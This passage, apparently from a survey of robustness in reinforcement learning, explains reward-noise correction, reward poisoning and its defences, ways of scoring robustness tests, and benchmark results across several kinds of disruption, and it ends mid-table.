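If the tester knows how often each reward is misreported, the agent can learn from corrected values instead. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give a method for this. Suppose the true reward is 1 or 0, a 1 is misread as 0 with probability 0.2, and a 0 is misread as 1 with probability 0.1. We want a value $x$ to use when the report is 1 and a value $y$ to use when it is 0, so that the average is right in both cases:

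$$0.8x + 0.2y = 1, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = 0$$

The second equation gives $x = -9y$. Substituting this into the first gives $-7y = 1$, so

$$y = -\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx -0.14, \qquad x = \frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 1.29$$

The averages are then correct:

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} - 0.2 \times \frac{0.1}{0.7} = \frac{0.70}{0.7} = 1, \qquad 0.1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} - 0.9 \times \frac{0.1}{0.7} = 0$$

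In general, let $e_+$ be the probability of misreading the higher reward $r_+$ and $e_-$ the probability of misreading the lower reward $r_-$. The corrected values are

$$x = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad y = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

With more than two reward levels, the method uses a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability of each reported reward for each true reward. Inverting the matrix gives the corrected rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the optimal values with the corrected rewards under the usual conditions.

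The correction is not always necessary. Without it, the average report in the example is 0.8 for a true 1 and 0.1 for a true 0, which is $0.1 + 0.7r$ for a true reward $r$. Multiplying all rewards by 0.7 does not change the best policy, and adding 0.1 matters only if the agent can affect the length of the episode. But if $e_+ + e_-$ is greater than 1, the multiplying factor, $1 - e_+ - e_-$, is negative and the agent learns to prefer the worse reward.

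Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200. They misreported some of these rewards as −1. The table gives scores for dueling DQN, an algorithm that estimates action values with neural networks.

| Noise rate | Uncorrected | Corrected, known rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 188 | 181 | 186 |
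| 0.3 | 169 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 195 | 191 |

If the noise rate is the chance that a reward is misreported, the average reported reward per step is 0.4 at a rate of 0.3 and −0.4 at 0.7. At the higher rate, the uncorrected agent therefore maximizes its reported return by dropping the pole as soon as possible, which would explain the score of 12.

### Estimating the error rates

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by majority vote. For each state and action, the program treats the most common report as the true reward and counts the others as errors. It then pools the counts over all states and actions and updates them as more reports arrive.

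This works only if the true reward for each state and action is fixed. If a switch gives a reward of 1 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the rest, its reports look the same as those of a switch that always gives 1 but is misread 20% of the time. The vote also gives the wrong reward if more than half of the reports are false. In CartPole at a noise rate of 0.7, a plain vote would give −1 as the reward for balancing the pole. The score of 191 with estimated rates therefore needs another explanation, such as additional information in the program or a different meaning of the noise rate.

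Pooling the counts assumes the error rates are the same everywhere. If a switch jammed only in cell 3, the pooled estimate would correct too little there and too much elsewhere. The method also needs repeated visits to the same state, which are rare when the state is an image. For Atari games, Wang and colleagues treated neighbouring frames as a single state.

Even with known rates, the correction fails as $e_+ + e_-$ approaches 1, because at 1 the reports no longer depend on the true reward. With error rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the corrected values are 6 and −4. When the true reward is 1, their standard deviation is 5, compared with 0.57 in the first example, so the agent needs about 77 times as many reports to get an equally precise average.

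The Atari results were uneven. With a noise rate of 0.3 and estimated error rates, the correction raised PPO's total raw score over five games by 81%, but 70% of that gain came from Carnival, where the score rose from 920 to 4,094. The score on Phoenix hardly changed, and the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

Averaging is enough when the noise has a mean of zero. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a network to predict the reward and gave PPO the prediction instead of the noisy reward. On Hopper, this reduced performance by about 8% without noise, but improved it by about 33% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4. But averaging cannot remove a bias. In Wang and colleagues' CartPole tests, agents that only averaged the rewards generally failed to find the best policy, while averaging the corrected rewards often sped up learning.

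### Deliberate poisoning

In *reward poisoning*, an attacker alters the rewards during training so that the agent learns a worse policy or a specific policy the attacker wants. The damage remains in the frozen policy after the attack ends.

The attacker may need to alter very few rewards. If two actions again have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, adding 6 to one in fifty of the second action's rewards raises its average to 1.02, so the agent comes to prefer it. Errors of the same size and frequency but with random signs would average out. The attacker can also subtract the same total from the first action's rewards, so that someone monitoring only the overall average would notice nothing.

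Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that any agent can be misled if nothing limits how the rewards may be corrupted. Anyone claiming robustness to poisoning therefore needs to state the limits on the attack, such as the share of rewards the attacker can alter and the size of each change, and whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Within such limits, simple defences can help. If each state-action pair has a fixed true reward and the attacker alters fewer than half of the rewards reported for a pair, the median of those reports is correct even when their average is far off. Checking a random sample of rewards against an independent measurement can also reveal an attack that can't be detected from the reported rewards alone.

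### Training for an uncertain reward

A designer may instead be unsure what the true reward should be. *Reward-robust* training looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set $\mathcal U$ of plausible reward functions:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal U} J(\pi, \tilde r)$$

Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and these estimates may be too high by up to 0.4 in total. Always taking the first action guarantees only 0.6. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees $0.95 - 0.2 = 0.75$ on average, because each action's error counts only half the time. This is one reason rewarding a policy for randomness can make it robust to reward errors.

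Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that $\mathcal U$ usually contains many reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping and so rank all policies the same way. If two actions lead to the same next state, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 are equivalent to rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, because only the difference of 0.5 matters. When estimates are noisy, an adversary can waste its search moving between equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore keep one representative of each group of equivalent reward functions. To save computation, their practical algorithm finds this representative only for the designer's original reward and trains with a regularizer, such as a bonus for randomness.

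They prove that keeping only the representatives leaves the worst-case return unchanged, but the proof assumes that shaping adds nothing to the return from the start. Without this assumption, the worst case can change. If an episode ends after one of two actions, and each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If we subtract the second action's reward from both, the first reward can be anything from −1 to 1 and the second is always 0. Always taking the first action then has a worst-case return of −1. The subtraction preserves the ranking of policies under each reward function, but it changes how returns compare across reward functions, which the worst case depends on.

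Liu and colleagues report higher returns than the robust methods they compared against, and smaller losses when the rewards changed. The same redundancy can weaken a test, because a reward change that amounts only to shaping does not change the best policy. A good result under such a change is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Noisy and late rewards on Hopper

Chen and colleagues trained agents for Hopper with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant error in the reward, each with a size of 0.5 per step. They used five training runs per method. Errors of the same size per step can have different effects on the return. Over 1,000 steps, the sum of independent noise has a standard deviation of about 16, while a constant error adds up to 500.

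Hopper is also an unusual task for testing a constant error, because the episode ends when the robot falls. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that a reward of 1 for every step would be enough to teach the robot to hop forward, because it cannot stay upright by standing still or hopping backwards. An agent could therefore do well on Hopper with rewards that contain almost no information about speed. A task with a fixed episode length, such as HalfCheetah, would not have this problem.

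Chen and colleagues also delayed the rewards, withholding them for 4, 16, 32 or 64 steps and then delivering their sum. Any remainder was delivered at the end of the episode. With an interval of four, the corridor robot would receive 0, 0, 0, −4 instead of −1 at each step. The total is the same, but the agent cannot tell which actions earned it. The reported reward also depends on earlier steps, which violates the Markov property. Adding the withheld total and the time until the next delivery to the state would restore the property.

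Longer intervals make learning harder. With Chen and colleagues' PPO settings, each step of delay multiplies a reward's direct influence on an action's update by $0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$. A reward that arrives 3 steps late keeps 83% of that influence, but one 63 steps late keeps only 2%. The value estimate could make up for this if it accounted for the withheld rewards, but Hopper's observation does not include them. Chen and colleagues plot the results for noisy and delayed rewards but draw no separate conclusion about them in their discussion.

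### Noise in safety costs

When an agent has to keep a safety cost below a limit, constant errors in the reported cost matter even if all episodes have the same length. If the limit is 40 and a sensor reports only 90% of the true cost, an agent with a reported cost of 40 has a true cost of 44.4. Testers therefore need to record the true cost separately.

Gu and colleagues added zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to the cost that a Walker2d agent received at each step. They tested two safe learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without it.

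The reason zero-mean noise did so much harm to CRPO is unclear. CRPO compares the estimated cost with the limit to decide whether to raise the reward or lower the cost. The settings list a cost limit of 0.04 and a batch size of 150,000. If these mean an average cost per step and a number of steps, noise of 0.3 changes the batch average by only about 0.0008, or 2% of the limit. The noise could have done harm elsewhere in the update, or the difference could be due to chance, with only three training runs per setting.

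### When reward noise seems to help

Gu and colleagues also trained PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise in the reward and tested the policies without noise.

| Standard deviation of the reward noise in training | Return without noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 6,812 |
| 0.15 | 6,351 |

Both noisy settings outperformed the baseline, by 18% and 10%, whereas noise in the observations or actions lowered the return in their other tests. (One sentence in the caption gives the second noise level as 0.5, but the rest of the caption and the plot give 0.15.) Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance in ideal conditions, and Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that noise may help an agent explore. However, Gu and colleagues' experiment compares policies that were trained differently, so it does not measure how one policy responds to noise.

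Three training runs per setting are too few to establish a benefit. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents trained on HalfCheetah with tiny reward noise had an average return of 9,534, with a standard deviation of 1,219. Standard deviations for other settings there ranged from under 200 to over 1,500. If the standard deviation in Gu and colleagues' experiment was 1,000, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 816, and the larger gain, 1,061, is only 1.3 standard errors. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 14 runs per setting.

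The two gains are also not independent evidence, because both are measured against the same three baseline runs. If those runs happened to go badly, both noisy settings would look good. In a two-agent version of HalfCheetah, for which Gu and colleagues used five runs, noise in both agents' rewards lowered the return instead.

Two noise levels are also too few to show how the effect depends on noise strength. Results were better at the smaller level, which could mean that a little noise helps and more does harm, or could be chance. Both levels were also very small for this task. The baseline earned about 5.8 per step, and over an episode of 1,000 steps, independent noise of 0.10 changes the total by only about 3. A more informative test would include noise as large as the reward and errors that favour particular actions, which do not average out with more data.

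## Scoring a robustness test and finding its faults

Suppose two policies for the same task face the same disruption. Policy A's return falls from 100 to 60, and policy B's falls from 50 to 45. B keeps 90% of its nominal return and A keeps only 60%, but A is the better choice under this disruption because its return is still higher.

A stronger disruption could reverse that choice. If both losses grew in proportion to the strength, the two policies would perform equally well at about 1.4 times the tested strength, and B would be better beyond that.

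The same disagreement occurs in real results. Wibowo and colleagues calculated how much score camera-based driving policies lost when the weather and lighting changed in a simulator. In the hardest weather, a method called DrQ lost about 40% of its score and one called SRM lost about 51%, but SRM still scored higher, with 45 to DrQ's 23.

### Running the test

1. Measure the nominal score by running the policy without any disruption.
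2. Freeze the policy, or decide to let it keep learning.
3. Apply the disruption, with its full specification written down, and check that it is active.
4. Repeat with policies from several training runs.
5. Report the scores with and without the disruption, and how much they vary between training runs.

If the policy keeps learning, its earlier score is not a sufficient baseline, because it might have improved anyway. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents to find a target in a 30-by-30 grid and introduced a disruption after 250 of 400 episodes. When the disruption was rounding the policy network's outputs, PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 shortly before it began to 0.81 afterward. Copies that kept learning without rounding did better still, so the increase is not evidence that rounding helped.

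The check in step 3 needs more than the return. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, applied eight mild disruptions, such as 1% sensor noise or 10% more gravity, to 21 frozen HalfCheetah policies. They raised an alarm whenever a signal moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The reward triggered this alarm in 44.0% of the 168 trials. A set of four measures, based on how well observations and actions predict the next observation, triggered it in 89.3%. Four measures have more chances to raise a false alarm than one, and the study did not test for false alarms separately. However, the best single measure alone triggered the alarm in 73.2% of trials. A tester who sees no change in the return should therefore look at the disrupted quantity itself before concluding that the policy is robust.

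For step 4, the number of training runs matters more than the number of episodes. All episodes from one trained policy share its strengths and weaknesses, so 100 episodes from five policies are not 100 independent results. Chen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling training runs, not episodes.

### Five scores

| Score | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | Average return under the disruption | How much the policy lost |
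| Share kept | Disrupted return divided by nominal return | A poor nominal return |
| Worst case | Lowest result among those tested | How rare that result is |
| Average of the worst outcomes | Average of, say, the lowest 10% of episodes | Performance in the other 90% |
| Recovery time | Steps until performance reaches a target again | How far it fell first |

The share kept makes sense only if a return of zero means complete failure. The corridor robot's return fell from −3.33 to −5.00 on the sloping floor, so its share kept is 150%. Adding a constant to the return also changes the share. If every episode earned an extra 100, policies A and B would keep 80% and 97%, although neither would behave differently.

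Chen and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns between two fixed reference points for each task:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

For many tasks, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy. With reference points of −50 and −3.33, the corridor robot's score falls from 100 to 96. We have to use the same reference points for every method.

Suppose a policy returns 100 in 18 episodes, 20 in one and 0 in another. Its average return is 91, its worst is 0, and the average of its worst 10% is 10. A policy that always returns 85 has a lower average but is much safer. Estimating rare failures takes many episodes. If a policy fails in 5% of episodes, a test of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no failures, but a test of 100 has less than a 1% chance. "Worst case" can mean either the lowest return in a single episode or the lowest average return among several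 disruptions, so a report should specify which.

A method's apparent gain also depends on what it is compared with. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three offline methods that generate future states with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average of six standard algorithms. But all three build on IQL, a strong algorithm, and they beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the choice of base algorithm.

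### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several measurements into one *shift adaptation score* (SAS), for agents that keep learning after a change. They first rescale performance so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be the average performance in a window before the change and in a window of length $H$ after it. Let $Z_{\min}$ be the lowest performance in the second window and $Z_{\text{end}}$ the performance at its end. The recovery time $T$ runs from the change until performance reaches a chosen target after its lowest point. If the agent needs to recover but never reaches the target, $T = H$. If it needs no recovery, $T = 0$. The score is

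$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}\,\big[1 - (Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min})\big]\,(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}})$$

Suppose an agent averages 0.9 before the change. After the change, it falls to 0.3, averages 0.6 and ends at 0.8 without reaching a target of 0.9. Its $Z_{\text{final}}$ is then 0.69 and its SAS is 0.67.

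The formula can give a higher score to an agent that loses more performance. If a second agent performs identically after the change but averaged only 0.6 before it, its SAS is 0.63, lower than the first agent's, even though it lost less. The first agent's SAS would also rise to 0.70 if it had fallen to 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the same average and final performance, because a larger rebound reduces the penalty for slow recovery.

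Agents can also get nearly the same score in very different ways. The table gives averages over five training runs in the grid. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO. The observation disruption moved the agent's view by one cell in both directions.

| | A2C, rounded outputs | PPO, shifted view |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Lowest after | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| At the end | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Recovery time, out of 150 episodes | 60 | 87 |
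| SAS | 0.736 | 0.733 |

A2C hardly changed, while PPO got much worse and then ended well above its starting level. A2C's result is preferable if a temporary drop is unacceptable, and PPO's is preferable if only the final performance matters.

The recovery times are hard to interpret too. Every method had to reach 0.90 to count as recovered, which was higher than PPO's score before the change. An average of 60 episodes could also mean that three runs needed no recovery and two never recovered.

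Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of the change separately, as the difference between the success rates just before and just after it. But their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. When the starting positions changed, the immediate effect on DQN was −0.020, which is small but is the largest drop this measurement allows. These examples support their recommendation to report the SAS together with its components.

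### Weak adversaries

A policy can look robust because the adversary was poor at finding harmful disturbances. In the Ant tests described earlier, the same policy earned a return of 5,071 against one adversary and −841 against another with the same limit.

Adversaries differ in how they choose disturbances. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses three that disturb observations. The first moves the observation in a random direction. The second uses the policy's gradient to find a direction that changes the action, although a changed action may do no harm. The third looks for the direction that most lowers the critic's predicted return, so its effectiveness depends on the critic's accuracy. All three choose each disturbance from the current observation, whereas an adversary trained against the policy can learn from whole episodes to cause a small error that leads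 to a fall later.

Gradients can also be misleading. Suppose the corridor robot rounds its position reading to the nearest cell. A tiny change in the reading does not change the action, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the adversary no direction to follow. But an adversary that tried an error of 0.6 cells in cell 3 would make the robot read "4" and stop.

Some results suggest that a robustness test is faulty. An adversary that does no more harm than random noise of the same size is probably weak. If the adversary may use any disturbance up to a limit, raising the limit should not make it less harmful, because it can still use every disturbance the lower limit allowed. If lengthening the search keeps lowering the agent's return, the original search was too short.

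A robustness test should run each policy against several adversaries and report the lowest average return. At least one adversary should be trained from scratch against that policy, using the same number of training steps for every policy in the comparison. An adversary trained against an undefended policy may fail to exploit the weaknesses of a defended one.

### Matching strength between stages

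Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations do not make observation noise and action noise equally strong. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a policy computes a motor command by multiplying each of 17 readings by 0.5 and adding the results. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every reading changes the command by

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{17} \approx 0.21$$

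Noise of 0.1 added directly to the command changes it by only 0.1. The tester would have to reduce the noise on each sensor reading to about 0.049 to produce the same change.

For a neural network, one can measure this change directly. The tester records states from undisturbed episodes, computes the executed action in each state with the disruption ($\tilde a$) and without it ($a$), and calculates

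$$\Delta = \sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2}$$

The tester then adjusts the two strengths until $\Delta$ is the same for both stages. The tester should do this with one reference policy and use the resulting strengths for every other policy. If the strengths were matched separately for each policy, a policy that responds less to sensor noise would receive more of it, which would cancel the advantage the test is supposed to measure. This method doesn't work for changed dynamics, because they don't change the action executed in a given state. The tester could compare the change in the next state instead.

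Disruptions of the same size can still do different amounts of harm. Chen and colleagues tested a model that uses camera images to control a two-armed robot as it inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by 13% but reduced performance to a third of its nominal level. The strongest brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

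Plotting the return over a range of strengths is therefore better than comparing stages at a single strength. Chen and colleagues also mark the level they measured on the physical robot. Its delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians were both at the second of their four levels. Delay and noise have different units, but both values describe what this robot encounters, which is often a more useful basis for comparison than equal size.

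### Disruptions that no policy can overcome

If someone locks a door between cells 1 and 2 of the corridor, every policy that starts in cell 1 scores −50, so the test gives no information about which policy is more robust. This problem can be harder to spot in a complex task, where a low score could mean that the policy is bad or that the task has become impossible.

The method in *Reward-Preserving Attacks* is meant to keep the task possible during training by weakening the attack in critical states. For example, a disturbance that an agent could recover from in open terrain might make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route; otherwise, the disturbance has to be weaker there.

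Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the best return that any policy can achieve after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, $Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable under the strongest attack, and $Q^{\xi}(s,a)$ the best achievable under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is *α-reward-preserving* if, for every state and action,

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^0(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

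If $Q^0$ is 100, $Q^{\text{worst}}$ is 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to get a return of 68. At $\alpha = 1$ the attack cannot reduce the best achievable return, and at $\alpha = 0$ the attack faces no extra restriction.

The value of $\alpha$ also affects which route is best. The agent should switch to a safer route if the gain in worst-case return is more than roughly $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in nominal return. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers nominal return by 10 is worthwhile if it raises worst-case return by more than 15.

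For large problems nobody knows these best returns, so the method estimates them with neural networks, using a slightly delayed copy of the agent's policy. In each state it tries 40 attack strengths and finds the largest one whose estimated return is still above the threshold. It then draws a random strength that is below this maximum 99% of the time. The occasional stronger attacks give the networks data on their effects. Because the method relies on estimates for one policy, it does not guarantee that the task stays possible.

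The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah policy and continued its training for 30 million steps under observation attacks. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Against the main attack, the policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns than policies trained with random strengths, both with and without disruption. Against some other attacks, a policy trained for one particular strength did slightly better at that strength but worse at others.

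These results come from three training runs per setting on one task, and none of the tests changed the dynamics. HalfCheetah is also a mild test of the idea because its episodes do not end when the robot falls over, so it has nothing quite like the narrow bridge. The settings were chosen as the best in a search that used the same attacks as the final comparison, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

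A tester should not weaken a disruption that the policy will face just to keep the task possible. Training a separate policy specifically for that disruption helps estimate how much the tested policy could improve. If this specialist scores 90 and the tested policy 40, the tested policy has plenty of room to improve. If the specialist also scores 40, the task may be close to impossible under that disruption, although the specialist's training could also have failed.

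### Training and testing on the same disruption

*Reward-Preserving Attacks* also trained policies at fixed attack strengths. Each policy was robust at its training strength but much less so at significantly smaller or larger ones. Testing each policy only at its training strength would have made them all look robust.

Gu and colleagues warn that researchers often evaluate robust policies in one-off environments that may be too closely fitted to the proposed method. A shared benchmark reduces this problem but does not remove it. Chen and colleagues use domain randomization on their three walking and running robots, varying gravity, body shape and motor strength over the same range as in their mildest test level. A good score at that level shows that the training worked. The harsher levels test whether the policy performs well under larger changes of the same kind, but not under different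 kinds of change.

It is useful to report results separately for disruptions inside the training range, disruptions beyond it, and kinds of disruption that training did not include. The tester should also set aside some disruptions that are not used to choose settings, because someone who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test as part of training.

### High returns with broken safety limits

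A policy can maintain its return under a disruption by acting unsafely. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. They used 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a longer delay or a more slippery handle. They also recorded a cost related to the arm's joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode.

| Method | Opened the drawer | Stayed within the cost budget |
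|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO, trained with random physical parameters | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO, trained to limit the cost as well | 99.6% | 84% |

The two methods are equally good by success rate alone, but DR-PPO exceeded the budget in every episode. Training for success under disruption did not produce safe behaviour on its own. This doesn't show that random physical parameters make a policy unsafe, because DR-PPO had no cost limit in its training objective.

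The safety score also counts an episode with a cost of 21 the same as one with a cost of 2,000, and an arm that never moved could stay within the budget every time. The most useful single figure is therefore the share of episodes that are both successful and safe. For SPiDR-PPO, the success and safety rates put this share between 83.6% and 84%. If a method succeeded in 80% of episodes and stayed within the budget in 80%, the share could be from 60% to 80%, so the tester would have to count the episodes that met both conditions.

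## Checking whether robustness to one disruption carries over to another

An agent chooses between two doors and a passage. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and a signal shows which is which. The passage gives 0.6. Policy T follows the signal, and policy S always takes the passage. The table gives their average returns.

| Disruption | Policy T | Policy S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6 |
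| Observation: the signal is wrong half the time | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Action: with probability 0.3, a random choice replaces the agent's | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Transition dynamics: a rockfall blocks the passage half the time, and S earns 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the replacement is equally likely to be any of the three options, so its average reward is $(1 + 0 + 0.6)/3 \approx 0.53$. T's average reward is therefore $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.53 = 0.86$.

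A reward disruption has to occur during training to affect what an agent does. If the reported reward for the passage is 1.1, a new learner will pick S and earn a true return of 0.6. A copy of T that finished training earlier still earns 1.

A tester who disrupted only the signal would choose S, and one who blocked only the passage would choose T. Each policy is robust to one disruption but not to the other.

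### Why each stage needs its own remedy

When the signal is unreliable, the agent should depend on it less. T and S earn the same if the signal is right 60% of the time, so below that level the passage is better. Taking more readings can also help if their errors are independent. If each reading is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. But a signal that is wrong half the time contains no information, so more readings won't help.

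When a passage is blocked, the agent should instead depend more on the signal. The same conflict can arise in larger tasks. A smoothing penalty makes a policy respond less to small changes in its readings, but a robot on a slippery floor may need to respond strongly to the first sign of a slip.

Neither remedy helps with the random actions. The replacement action doesn't depend on what the agent chose, so a policy that would earn $x$ with working controls earns $0.7x + 0.16$. The best policy therefore stays the same, and only repairing the controls would recover the loss. In a longer task, the agent could also avoid places where one wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

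The remedy for the false reward is to check or correct the reports before the agent learns from them. Making the agent more cautious would not help, because the false report already favours the cautious option.

### Noise in observations and actions on HalfCheetah

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah without disruption, then added Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions during testing. The two kinds of noise led to quite different results for the same algorithm. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns.

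| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in observations | Noise in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Noise of 0.10 removed 84% of the return when it was in the observations and 34% when it was in the actions. Equal noise values are not equally strong disruptions, so this does not prove that observation errors are worse in general. But someone who had tested only the actions, and found that the policy kept two-thirds of its return, could easily have expected it to cope with slightly noisy sensors. (Training with noisy rewards seemed to improve the return, but that experiment compared different policies.)

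### Changed backgrounds and changed cameras

To test whether robustness carries over between disruptions, we need to compare several methods on each. Wibowo and colleagues do this with results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for policies that act on camera images. In its Adroit tasks, a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. The video condition adds a moving background and lights, while the camera condition changes the camera's position, angle and field of view. The table gives success rates in percent for three learning methods. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published plots.

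| Method | Training | Video, easy | Video, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 66 | 56 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 66 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G lost 35% of its training performance under the hard video changes and 81% under the hard camera changes. SGQN lost 64% and 43%, respectively. The two methods were almost equal in the easy conditions, so the difference would not have shown up if only those had been tested. VRL3 failed almost completely when the background moved, yet it did better than PIE-G under the hard camera changes.

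Wibowo and colleagues classify the video changes as disruptions to transition dynamics, but under the narrower definition of the state discussed earlier, both kinds of change are observation disruptions. In that case, the results show that robustness may not carry over even between two disruptions at the same stage.

Their figures for Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks, show that a large advantage under one disruption can also shrink sharply under another. When the background changed, seven methods scored between 48 and 305. When a different model of arm replaced the one used in training, they all scored between 76 and 103. In a driving simulator, SVEA had the best score in mildly changed weather, 98, but scored 3.3 on new road layouts. DrQ had the worst score in that weather, 32, but the best on the new roads, 16.

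### Five disruptions in one grid world

These benchmarks do not test every part of the loop in the same environment. Wibowo and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment in the 30-by-30 grid world described earlier. DQN, A2C and PPO trained for 250 episodes without disruption, then continued for 150 episodes with one of five changes:

- The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions.
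- The program rounded the outputs of the policy or value network.
- Obstacles that had stood still began to move one cell per step.
- The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- The penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both fell from 10 to 1.

The table gives average success rates over five training runs, for the last 50 episodes before the change and all 150 after it.

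| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Shifted view | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Rounded outputs | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| New starting side | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| New reward values | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

DQN did best with moving obstacles and worst with the shifted view, while PPO did the reverse. A2C did best with the new starting side. Ranking the algorithms by Wibowo and colleagues' shift adaptation score leaves the leader the same for every change except rounding, where PPO comes first.

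DQN also learns from stored experience, some of it from before the change, which might have slowed its recovery from the shifted view. But A2C's success rate also fell sharply, and A2C does not store old experience.

The agents kept learning, so this experiment measures how well they adapted, not how robust a frozen policy would be. It also tested only one size of each change. Wibowo and colleagues warn that several differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. The opposite results for DQN and PPO are among the largest differences in the table, so they are the strongest evidence here that the best algorithm depends on the disruption.

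### A comparison of 273 disruptions

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. It covers 273 configurations, each combining a task with a disruption of a given strength. In the main part, they tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones on 220 configurations, covering walking and running, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control.

The robust methods scored higher than the non-robust methods at all four disruption levels, but their average lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the disruptions grew stronger. On this scale, a random policy typically scores 0 and a strong reference policy 100.

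The average advantage is evidence of robustness to changed dynamics and to weak or strong motors, but not to faulty sensors. By our count, 136 of the 220 configurations change gravity, body shape, friction or wind. Another 76 change motor strength, the remaining 8 alter the direction or size of the agent's chosen action, and none disrupts the observations.

Part of a method's apparent gain can come from its base algorithm, as the previous section showed for three offline methods. The table gives the gains of the other types of method over their own base algorithms.

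| Type of method | Gain over base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule or the agent's inputs | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, changes the physical environment in training | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gained less because the fixed data they train on covers few of the tested disruptions. Offline methods also tend to update cautiously, which may limit their gains.

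Another 44 configurations, mostly on Hopper, separate the stages. Chen and colleagues list each method's intended target, so we can compare it with the results. The table gives the best online method for each kind of disruption.

| Disruption tested | Best online method | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | ATLA-SA-PPO | Observations |
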